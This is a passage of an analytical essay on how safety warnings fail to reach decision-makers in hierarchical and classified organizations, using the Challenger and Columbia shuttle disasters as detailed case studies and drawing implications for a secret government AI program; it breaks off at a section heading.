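# Raising safety concerns inside hierarchical and classified organizations, and what it implies for a secret AI program

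## What keeps a warning from being heard: the basic ideas

Organizations that run dangerous technology rely on their staff to spot trouble early. Engineers, operators and researchers often see a fault well before the people who could halt the work, and their warnings may have to pass through several layers of rank to reach those people. Management scholars, sociologists and accident investigators have spent decades studying why so many warnings stall on the way. Government secrecy adds further obstacles by limiting whom a worried employee may talk to and what outsiders can find out.

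In June 2026 President Trump directed US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and updated the policies for overseeing it (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A government-run AI project, which some have proposed, would make even more of the research secret. If a researcher in a secret program tests a new model and gets a dangerous result a few weeks before the agency plans to start using it, what must happen for that result to change the plan?

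Someone has to notice the problem, judge it abnormal and speak up. The warning then has to reach a person with authority, who has to believe it and act on it. If any of these six steps fails, the plan doesn't change. We can compare cases as different as shuttle launches, ship collisions and leaking weapons plants by asking at which step the warning stopped. Most of the well-documented cases are American, so the lessons may not fully apply in other countries, which have different secrecy laws and habits of deference.

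### Where the chain breaks

Whether anyone notices a danger depends on who holds which information. One team may run a test while another keeps the records of earlier failures, and the danger may show only when somebody compares the two. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's division of labor and layers unintentionally keep knowledge from decision-makers. According to a short summary of Vaughan's book on the patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 2005), knowledge inside NASA had dispersed into silos, and a tendency toward secrecy within each silo made this worse.

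People can also see a problem and not recognize it as unusual. Vaughan's best-known idea, the normalization of deviance, describes how people gradually come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how NASA's engineers kept repairing a flaw in the shuttle's booster seals, and as the shuttle kept returning safely, the agency came to regard the flaw as an acceptable risk. An AI researcher whose last five models all showed a mild form of some bad behavior might likewise dismiss it in the sixth as a known issue. A confidential hotline would make no difference, because the researcher would see nothing to report.

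Speaking is the link that management scholars have studied most. They call it voice, which means telling someone with power to act about a problem when silence would be easier. A standard definition from the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, which appears in *Investigating voice in action teams*, describes voice as informal, discretionary communication to people who might be able to take action, intended to bring about improvement. Grumbling to a colleague over lunch therefore doesn't count. Dissent, which is narrower and usually riskier, means openly disagreeing with a decision or policy of one's own organization. A technician who reports a cracked seal is using voice, while an engineer who tells the launch director that the decision to fly is wrong is also dissenting.

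Silence is harder to observe. *Understanding the Link Between Burnout and Sub-Optimal Care*, an article about health care, defines it as withholding one's genuine view from people who could change things. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect their staff, distinguishes this from having no view to withhold. A manager who hears no objections at a meeting cannot tell whether the staff are holding back or have stopped finding the problem strange. The two cases need different remedies, because protection from punishment can help only people who already have something to say.

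*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes in its literature review between silence from fear of the consequences and silence from a belief that nothing will change. A research summary from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that the second attitude, apathy, may be more common. If so, a rule against retaliation would leave many people quiet until they had seen someone else's warning make a difference.

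People who raise a concern usually take it to a supervisor, who may have no power over the decision. Managers then have to pass the warning up, and each one who does so shortens it and decides how alarming to make it sound. Some never pass it on. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the management practices that studies most often connect with silence, which include providing no channel for concerns, routinely failing to respond to suggestions, and treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions. Managers may also see bad news as a threat to the organization, and the person who brings it then loses credibility before anyone looks at the evidence.

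People also have a more legitimate reason to doubt early warnings, which tend to rest on little data because the event that would settle the matter has not happened. The Challenger engineers recommended against launching in the cold, but according to Columbia Magazine, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. Uncertainty favors going ahead if the objector has to show that a system is dangerous, but it favors waiting if the program's managers have to show that it is safe.

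A recipient may believe a warning and still not act on it, because the schedule is fixed or the decision belongs to another office. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* reports that inquiries into failures of care have found that staff concerns often went unaddressed until a disaster. But those inquiries followed disasters, and warnings that worked seldom prompt one, so the finding doesn't show how often hospitals respond well. Some warnings are also mistaken, and a leader who stopped work for every warning would finish very little. An organization can reasonably offer a decision by someone who understands the objection and has the power to act on it.

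A warning that passes through a chain of people can often fail to get through even when each link is fairly reliable. If each of six links worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would get through about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). These figures are only illustrative, and real links are not independent, because a manager who brushes off one warning teaches the next person to keep quiet. A second route to the top improves the odds, which is one reason to create hotlines and appoint outside reviewers.

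### Leaving, speaking and staying

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organization gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Leaving is usually easy, while complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money, and may not change anything. Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes leaving harder and so gives people a reason to try complaining first. Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice, because an organization that dissatisfied people can easily leave may lose the members who would have pushed it to improve.

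The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that loyalty in Hirschman's scheme was an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term Hirschman could adjust to explain almost any outcome. Barry also denied that people have to choose between exit and voice. They can resign with or without protesting, and many stay and say nothing.

Barry's objection matters a lot for secret work. An engineer who quits an ordinary company can often describe the problem in public, at some legal risk. Someone who quits a classified program must still keep its secrets and may not take classified documents as proof, so they mostly can't explain why they resigned. In Hirschman's hydraulic model, this blocked exit should push more people to complain internally. But it also deprives them of a threat that might have made their managers listen.

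### How classified work is organized

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to approved people because its release could harm national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the US system broadly aims to make it less likely that people or foreign nations will obtain government information and use it against the country. Much of the system is based on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification from within the National Archives, publishes the order's text. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs many nuclear secrets.

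Officials classify information at three levels, based on the harm a leak could reasonably cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. They may classify scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A test showing that a military AI model can do something dangerous could easily fall under both. Basic research with no clear connection to national security is supposed to stay open. A safety finding can be restricted before any official has ruled on it, because a contractor's employee who produces a result that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

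Under the order, a person needs three things to see classified information: a favorable decision on eligibility (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning that their official job requires that specific information. The government can later suspend or withdraw the clearance. Whoever holds the information must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need to know before sharing it. If our researcher wants to ask a friend in a neighboring program whether their model does the same thing, the researcher must first determine whether the friend is allowed to hear the question.

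Agencies further divide their most sensitive work into compartments, each open only to named people who have a need to know as well as a clearance. One formal version is the special access program, which only a handful of senior officials can create. They must either be following a statute or find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules are not enough. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small". An agency head may also limit ISOO's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs. ISOO checks whether officials classify information properly. Other people are responsible for judging whether the technology is safe, and they also need permission to enter the program.

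Much of this work happens in secure rooms, where staff leave their phones outside and use computers cut off from the public internet. Nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorization, so a worried employee cannot take a graph home to study or email it to a former professor. People with access must also generally submit articles, books and talks about their work for prepublication review, in which an agency checks them for classified information.

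Many people in these programs work for private companies under contract to an agency. They answer to their employer, which depends on the agency for its income. A researcher may therefore have to persuade a company manager to give bad news to a customer who does not want to hear it. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch were in that position, although their work was not secret in the way these programs are.

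### What secrecy adds to ordinary confidentiality

An employee who breaks a private company's confidentiality agreement can lose a job or face a lawsuit, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime. With classified information, criminal law applies much more readily to simply telling someone. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, a person who willfully passes national defense information to somebody not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. Under Executive Order 13526, government staff and contractors can face lesser penalties for negligence alone, including reprimand, suspension without pay, removal and loss of access. An employee who misjudges whom it is safe to tell can therefore get into serious trouble without meaning to leak anything, and losing access can end the career of someone whose whole field requires a clearance.

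Secrecy also removes the outsiders who might have settled the argument. When a company sells a product, customers, academics, journalists and regulators can test it, and their findings may support an employee whom managers ignored. A manager in a classified program can reject a warning and hear no contrary evidence. The employee cannot bring in an independent expert unless the agency agrees.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorized access who thinks a classification is improper is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must provide an impartial review, a right of appeal to an interagency panel and protection from retribution. But these challenges only address whether information should be classified. A report on a dangerous flaw in a weapons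 system may be properly classified, in which case the procedure does not help the employee who wrote it. The order also creates no right that an employee could enforce against the government in court. Whistleblower laws provide other routes, with their own conditions.

In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head or a designee can authorize the release of classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify to receive it. This could matter a great deal in a fast-moving AI accident. But officials at the top of the agency hold this power, so a junior researcher's warning would have to get through most of the chain of command before anyone could authorize a release.

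### The case that secrecy helps

Secrecy may also make people more candid. Officials who expect their doubts to be published have a reason to keep them vague or not write them down. In a secret program, they can write that the program is failing with less fear that the memo will reach a rival country, a hostile legislator or a plaintiff's lawyer. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), reasoning that people who expect their remarks to become public may be less candid, although it still ordered President Nixon to surrender the White House tapes. The public record may also make secret programs look worse at responding to warnings than they are, because an objection that succeeded inside one tends to stay secret, while a disaster eventually attracts investigators.

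The strength of the argument depends on whom the employee fears. Secrecy protects the author of a frank memo from the press and the public, but not from the supervisor who reads it, writes the author's performance review and may have a say in whether the author keeps a clearance.

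## Challenger: how O-ring damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, traced the loss to a failed seal between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had been warning about the design of that joint since 1977, and a group of them argued against the launch the night before. No secrecy law stopped the engineers from speaking, and their written warnings repeatedly reached people with authority, but NASA continued to fly the shuttle.

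### The joint

Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster contained a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a lip on one fitted into a groove on the other, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap against hot gas. Putty on the inside shielded the rings from the heat. A shuttle had six of these "field joints", three on each booster, and a joint of a different design at each nozzle.

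At ignition, rising pressure had to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second, with the secondary ring as a backup. Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's reliable Titan rocket, which had only one ring per joint. But the Titan's insulation fitted together tightly enough to keep much of the gas away from the ring, while only the putty shielded Thiokol's rings.

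Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure inside the motor would push the metal parts of the joint together. In 1977 they filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint instead opened by as much as 0.052 inches. A gap that wide could leave the secondary O-ring touching nothing. Thiokol did not believe the test proved there was a serious problem and scheduled no further tests of the gap.

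Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. That October he reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also visited an O-ring manufacturer, where the staff's first reaction was that NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed to do.

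Marshall's managers eventually accepted part of Ray's case. In December 1982 they reclassified the joint as a part with no dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents listed the joint under its old classification long afterwards.

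### How each flight changed the standard

Diane Vaughan, whose work on the normalization of deviance came out of this case, described the years before the accident as a repeating cycle. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence for accepting the risk at the next review.

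The first damage in flight barely went through this cycle. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, although the designers had expected no gas to touch the rings. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, and nobody raised the damage at the readiness reviews before the next flight.

The whole cycle first occurred in early 1984. After a February flight, inspectors found erosion on two primary rings, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its analysts calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin of only about 5%. On March 30 NASA headquarters approved the next launch while accepting that some erosion might occur. Erosion of up to 0.090 inches no longer counted as a departure from the design, although any erosion had counted before.

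A safety check made O-ring damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure, but the higher pressure left holes in the putty that directed hot gas onto the rings. Field joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights. After the test pressure reached 200 pounds per square inch, damage appeared on more than half of missions, by the Rogers Commission's count. NASA and Thiokol both knew about this and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings had seated.

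In January 1985 a shuttle flew after a severe cold spell, with its O-rings at about 53°F. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol's engineers then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates slightly apart to imitate a joint opening. A real joint had well under a second to seal. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

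Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked for a full history of the erosion before the next flight. The 18-page analysis he took to the Marshall review included a warning that low temperature had made a leak past the primary ring more likely. By the headquarters review on February 21, the analysis had been reduced to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature. This step fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy well. Each level summarized for the one above, and the temperature warning, which would matter a year later, was lost without anyone needing to hide it.

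The most serious damage before the accident came from an April 1985 flight. A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, more than twice the maximum that Thiokol's latest model predicted. The secondary ring had eroded too. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally blocked further flights until engineers solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the six launches before Challenger's final one. He told the Commission that a constraint meant addressing the issue at each readiness review. Marshall attributed the damage to a leak test run at too low a pressure and raised the test pressure for nozzle joints.

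Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, on July 31 to warn that the same failure in a field joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix. The Commission later judged that this briefing contained enough to require a repair before the next flight. Thiokol set up a task force, which soon ran short of help. One of its members, the manager Robert Ebeling, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors. He later told a commissioner that he had not said so "to the right people".

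In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to clear old problems from its tracking list, and the company proposed closing the O-ring entries although the redesign was unfinished. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the Commission he had recommended this because someone had asked him to. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch.

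Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while management's figure was as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, so the engineers were far closer. Feynman compared the reasoning behind the launches to Russian roulette. Two dozen safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would survive 24 flights in a row about 38% of the time (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

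### The night of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling learned that forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. They predicted about 26°F at launch time. Ebeling called the seal engineers together and then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior booster manager at Kennedy Space Center. McDonald asked Marshall's office there to arrange a conference call and told Ebeling that the recommendation should come from the engineers, not from program management.

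During a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's staff said the launch should wait. Judson Lovingood, the deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. He advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions, and he did not call Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and slow the seal, which he likened to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he had no further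 data. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, and said something about having to wait until April to launch. He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful missions without one. He told the Rogers Commission that NASA's existing criteria set a 31°F limit for air temperature but no temperature limit for the joints.

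Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, at first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes to confer in private. Mulloy later denied directing Thiokol to reconsider, but McDonald testified that NASA had asked for a reassessment.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the structures work, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president then made the decision among themselves.

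The managers gave two main reasons for flying. First, rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches cut out of them, and the managers took this as a threefold margin over the worst relevant erosion. Second, if the primary ring was slow to seal, they expected the secondary ring to be in position. NASA had officially stopped relying on this backup in 1982, although it still acknowledged in its paperwork that the secondary ring could work in the first instants after ignition.

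Lund told the Rogers Commission that he did not realize until days later that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the motor would fail, since every earlier motor had worked.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The managers had not polled the engineers in Utah, and Boisjoly thought he had already done all he could. McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz off the call. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the conditions the motor was qualified for.

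Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and didn't pass this on. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas, Kennedy's director Richard Smith, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official at the top of the chain, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said NASA would not have launched if his team had received the temperature information.

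Another contractor's warning reached the right people that morning but had little effect. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice from the launch pad could strike the vehicle. The president of its space transportation division wanted NASA to know that the company considered the launch unsafe, but at the 9 a.m. meeting his managers said only that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean that the risk was small and unquantifiable, and he proceeded. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission agreed with Aldrich that it was hard to find a no-launch recommendation in Rockwell's words, but still thought his decision questionable.

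### What the temperature record could have shown

The managers' discussion of temperature covered flights with O-ring damage but left out those without it. To tell whether damage was more common in the cold, they also needed to know how many cold flights there had been in total. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four of these were cool and three were warm, which made temperature seem unimportant when the undamaged flights were left out.

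The Commission's flight records include joint temperatures for all 24 earlier missions. The boosters from one sank at sea, which leaves 23:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

All four flights below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because I chose the 65°F cutoff after seeing the data.

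Among the 15 flights tested at the higher leak-test pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights but only two of the eleven warm ones. The higher pressure alone therefore doesn't explain the link between cold and damage, even though all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it.

Logistic regression uses the exact temperatures and models the log-odds of damage as a linear function of temperature, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT, where p is the probability of damage and T the temperature. Fitting the model to these flights gives a b of about −0.23, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by roughly a quarter. The fitted probability of damage is 50% at around 65°F and more than 99% at 31°F, the joint temperature that the Commission lists for Challenger.

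A shuttle could return safely with damaged O-rings. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic models to estimate the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure, which they put at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, where no data could check it. The estimates still give a strong reason to wait for a warmer day. But if the true risk was near 13%, a shuttle launched at 31°F would probably have returned safely, and the next review could have treated that temperature as within experience.

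People dispute whether the engineers should have made this argument themselves. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, plotted damage against temperature for every flight in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a booklet that reprints a chapter of his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*. He also marked the forecast of 26 to 29°F, which was far colder than any earlier flight. Tufte blamed the engineers for spreading the evidence over 13 charts, none of which showed both temperature and damage for all the flights. He believed nobody would have dared to launch after seeing the right plot.

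Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), in an article written with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers did not have the data. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the damaged flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other records in September 1985, but nobody had supplied them. Robison and his colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and of scoring general damage when the engineers were frightened of gas getting past a ring that had failed to seal. The engineers' evidence was mixed, because rings at 47 to 50°F had held in motors fired on the ground.

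Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his side has the better argument about blame, because Tufte's plot required numbers that the engineers had requested and not received. The plot does show what the organizations lost by never assembling those numbers. Marshall's managers kept asking for a quantified case, and a count of damaged flights by temperature would have given them one. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis.

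### Pressure from above, or people following the rules

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its own engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission believed that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

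Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that those rules, together with years of accepted damage, made the launch look normal to them. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers were expected to support an objection with numbers, and Boisjoly's judgment from looking at soot did not count as evidence. Reporting rules determined which problems went up the hierarchy, and a problem resolved at a lower level could stay there.

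Much of the testimony supports her. Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich because no launch criterion had been violated and the project had settled the matter at its own level. Lucas said Aldrich was outside his reporting channel. Robison and colleagues quote Hardy as saying that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk for a few hours of schedule. Even Brian Russell, who worked for Thiokol, thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review.

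But Marshall did not follow all the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the 1985 constraint apparently never got there. Reinartz's own deputy also advised him to alert Aldrich, and he chose not to. Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years in which erosion became routine, when many people took part in decisions that each looked reasonable. The Commission's account fits the final night better, because Thiokol's managers reversed a clear recommendation within hours of their customer objecting to it, with little new evidence. Mason denied that the customer's comments had much effect on him, and nobody can disprove this. Replacing the managers might have changed that night's decision, but new managers would have inherited the same records, which described O-ring damage as an acceptable risk.

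Boisjoly told the Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide for themselves, and that they had made a tough decision under pressure. He objected that they had made him prove the launch unsafe. He also testified that tests of the ring's first moments after ignition had made him comfortable enough to keep the shuttle flying in normal temperatures. According to the article he later co-wrote, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, but they had lost that argument in August 1985. By January they were asking only for a temperature limit.

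### After the testimony

The Commission learned of the conference call from McDonald, according to the Online Ethics Center. He and Boisjoly then testified in detail about how Thiokol had reversed itself. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that people both praised and condemned them. Thiokol moved both men away from their previous responsibilities. After Rogers objected publicly and members of Congress pressured the company, Thiokol gave McDonald a leading role in redesigning the joint.

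Boisjoly had a harder time. He was isolated at work, went on medical leave and did not return to Thiokol. He later lectured on engineering ethics, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988. He wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organization had adequately changed its approach to risk since the accident.

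## Columbia: requests for images that went nowhere

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam was about two feet long and struck at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). It broke one of the heat-resistant reinforced carbon-carbon panels that formed the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people aboard.

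NASA staff saw the foam strike on film the day after launch. Over the next few days, engineers tried three times to get the military to photograph the wing. The manager who ended the effort to get images never asked the engineers analyzing the damage whether they needed any. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers had listened to the engineers' case before rejecting it.

### From safety problem to repair job

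NASA originally specified that the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, so designers required the heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that technicians replaced more than 300.

*Report Volume I* (2003), by the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes how NASA came to accept foam damage. NASA at first logged large foam losses as "in-flight anomalies", which engineers normally had to resolve before the next launch. In 1990 its staff began calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, or one for technicians to repair between flights. In 1992 NASA launched a mission while the previous flight's foam anomaly was still open. Staff also described foam strikes as "in-family", or within past experience.

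Debris had already endangered a shuttle in 1988, when a piece of a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile and may have prevented a burn-through. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the second day of that flight.

In October 2002 a foot-long chunk of foam came off Atlantis's tank and hit a booster. It came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts joining the tank to the shuttle. The piece that later hit Columbia came from the same part of its tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging the Atlantis foam loss as an anomaly. Managers instead told the tank office to study the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after two more missions, the second being Columbia's.

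At a readiness review that month, the tank office's manager argued that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. NASA's safety office put the chance of the ramp holding at 99%. The Board later found that ramps had lost foam on about 10% of missions, which implies a 19% chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the next two flights (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the argument for flying, and the reviewers relabeled foam loss an "accepted risk" without changing the tank.

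Managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's flight, read the October argument again five days after launch and called it "lousy" in an email to her boss. The Board thought she was already worrying about the next mission, which she was due to help manage. A serious foam problem would delay that mission.

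### Who asked for pictures

None of NASA's launch cameras had a clear view of the impact. One lost track of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The Board's account of the flight, which Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* reprints, identifies three requests for military images:

| Who asked | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | January 17 | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, who called a military representative there on January 22 |
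| Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | January 21 | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, who called a Defense Department support office |
| Rodney Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | January 21 | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's own engineering department |

White was passing on concerns from employees on the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers. Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, told Shack that without better pictures, the damage estimates might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Requests usually went through the flight's managers, but those managers had taken little part in the team's work, so the engineers went through Rocha's department. As a result, shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers would like to have rather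 than an operational need.

US Strategic Command began looking for suitable equipment on the morning of January 22, after Hale's call. Austin told Ham about the requests, and she asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, but they all said no. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of the request, NASA's military liaison cancelled it and told Strategic Command that NASA had found its own resources.

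Ham was concerned that turning the shuttle to expose the wing would interrupt experiments. According to notes the Board obtained, she also said that NASA could do nothing even if it found damage. She and other managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough, because earlier ones had been poor. But according to the Board, nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the best military systems could do. Nobody at NASA or its main contractors had tried to find out how good the images would be, either. Although Columbia's mission was public, its managers were making a safety decision about a classified tool.

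In July 2003, Ham defended herself by saying she had never received a formal request for images (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). This is consistent with the Board's timeline, since Hale and Austin had approached the military informally and Rocha had emailed his own department. But it is a weak defense, because she knew somebody wanted images and stopped the effort without finding out why.

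Managers may also have been wrong that nothing could be done. NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a launch in March, and a study for the Board found that a hurried rescue flight might have reached Columbia before its crew ran out of breathable air. A rescue would have been dangerous and would have depended on finding the hole early in Columbia's flight.

### The need for a "mandatory need"

The Debris Assessment Team learned of the decision secondhand. A contractor manager told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. The team had decided that it could not meet the standard. It needed the images to show that the damage was dangerous, but it had to show this before NASA would seek them.

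Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal the "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and quoted NASA's safety posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and had deferred to management after raising the matter with Shack.

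The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected managers to refuse again unless he had definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised Rocha's concern with a flight director anyway. The flight director checked with a senior official and replied that he considered it "a dead issue".

Other team members told the Board that people who questioned a mission's safety risked ridicule from their peers and managers. NASA's safety staff gave them little support. O'Connor heard about a possible request for images and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

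### A forty-minute briefing becomes three minutes

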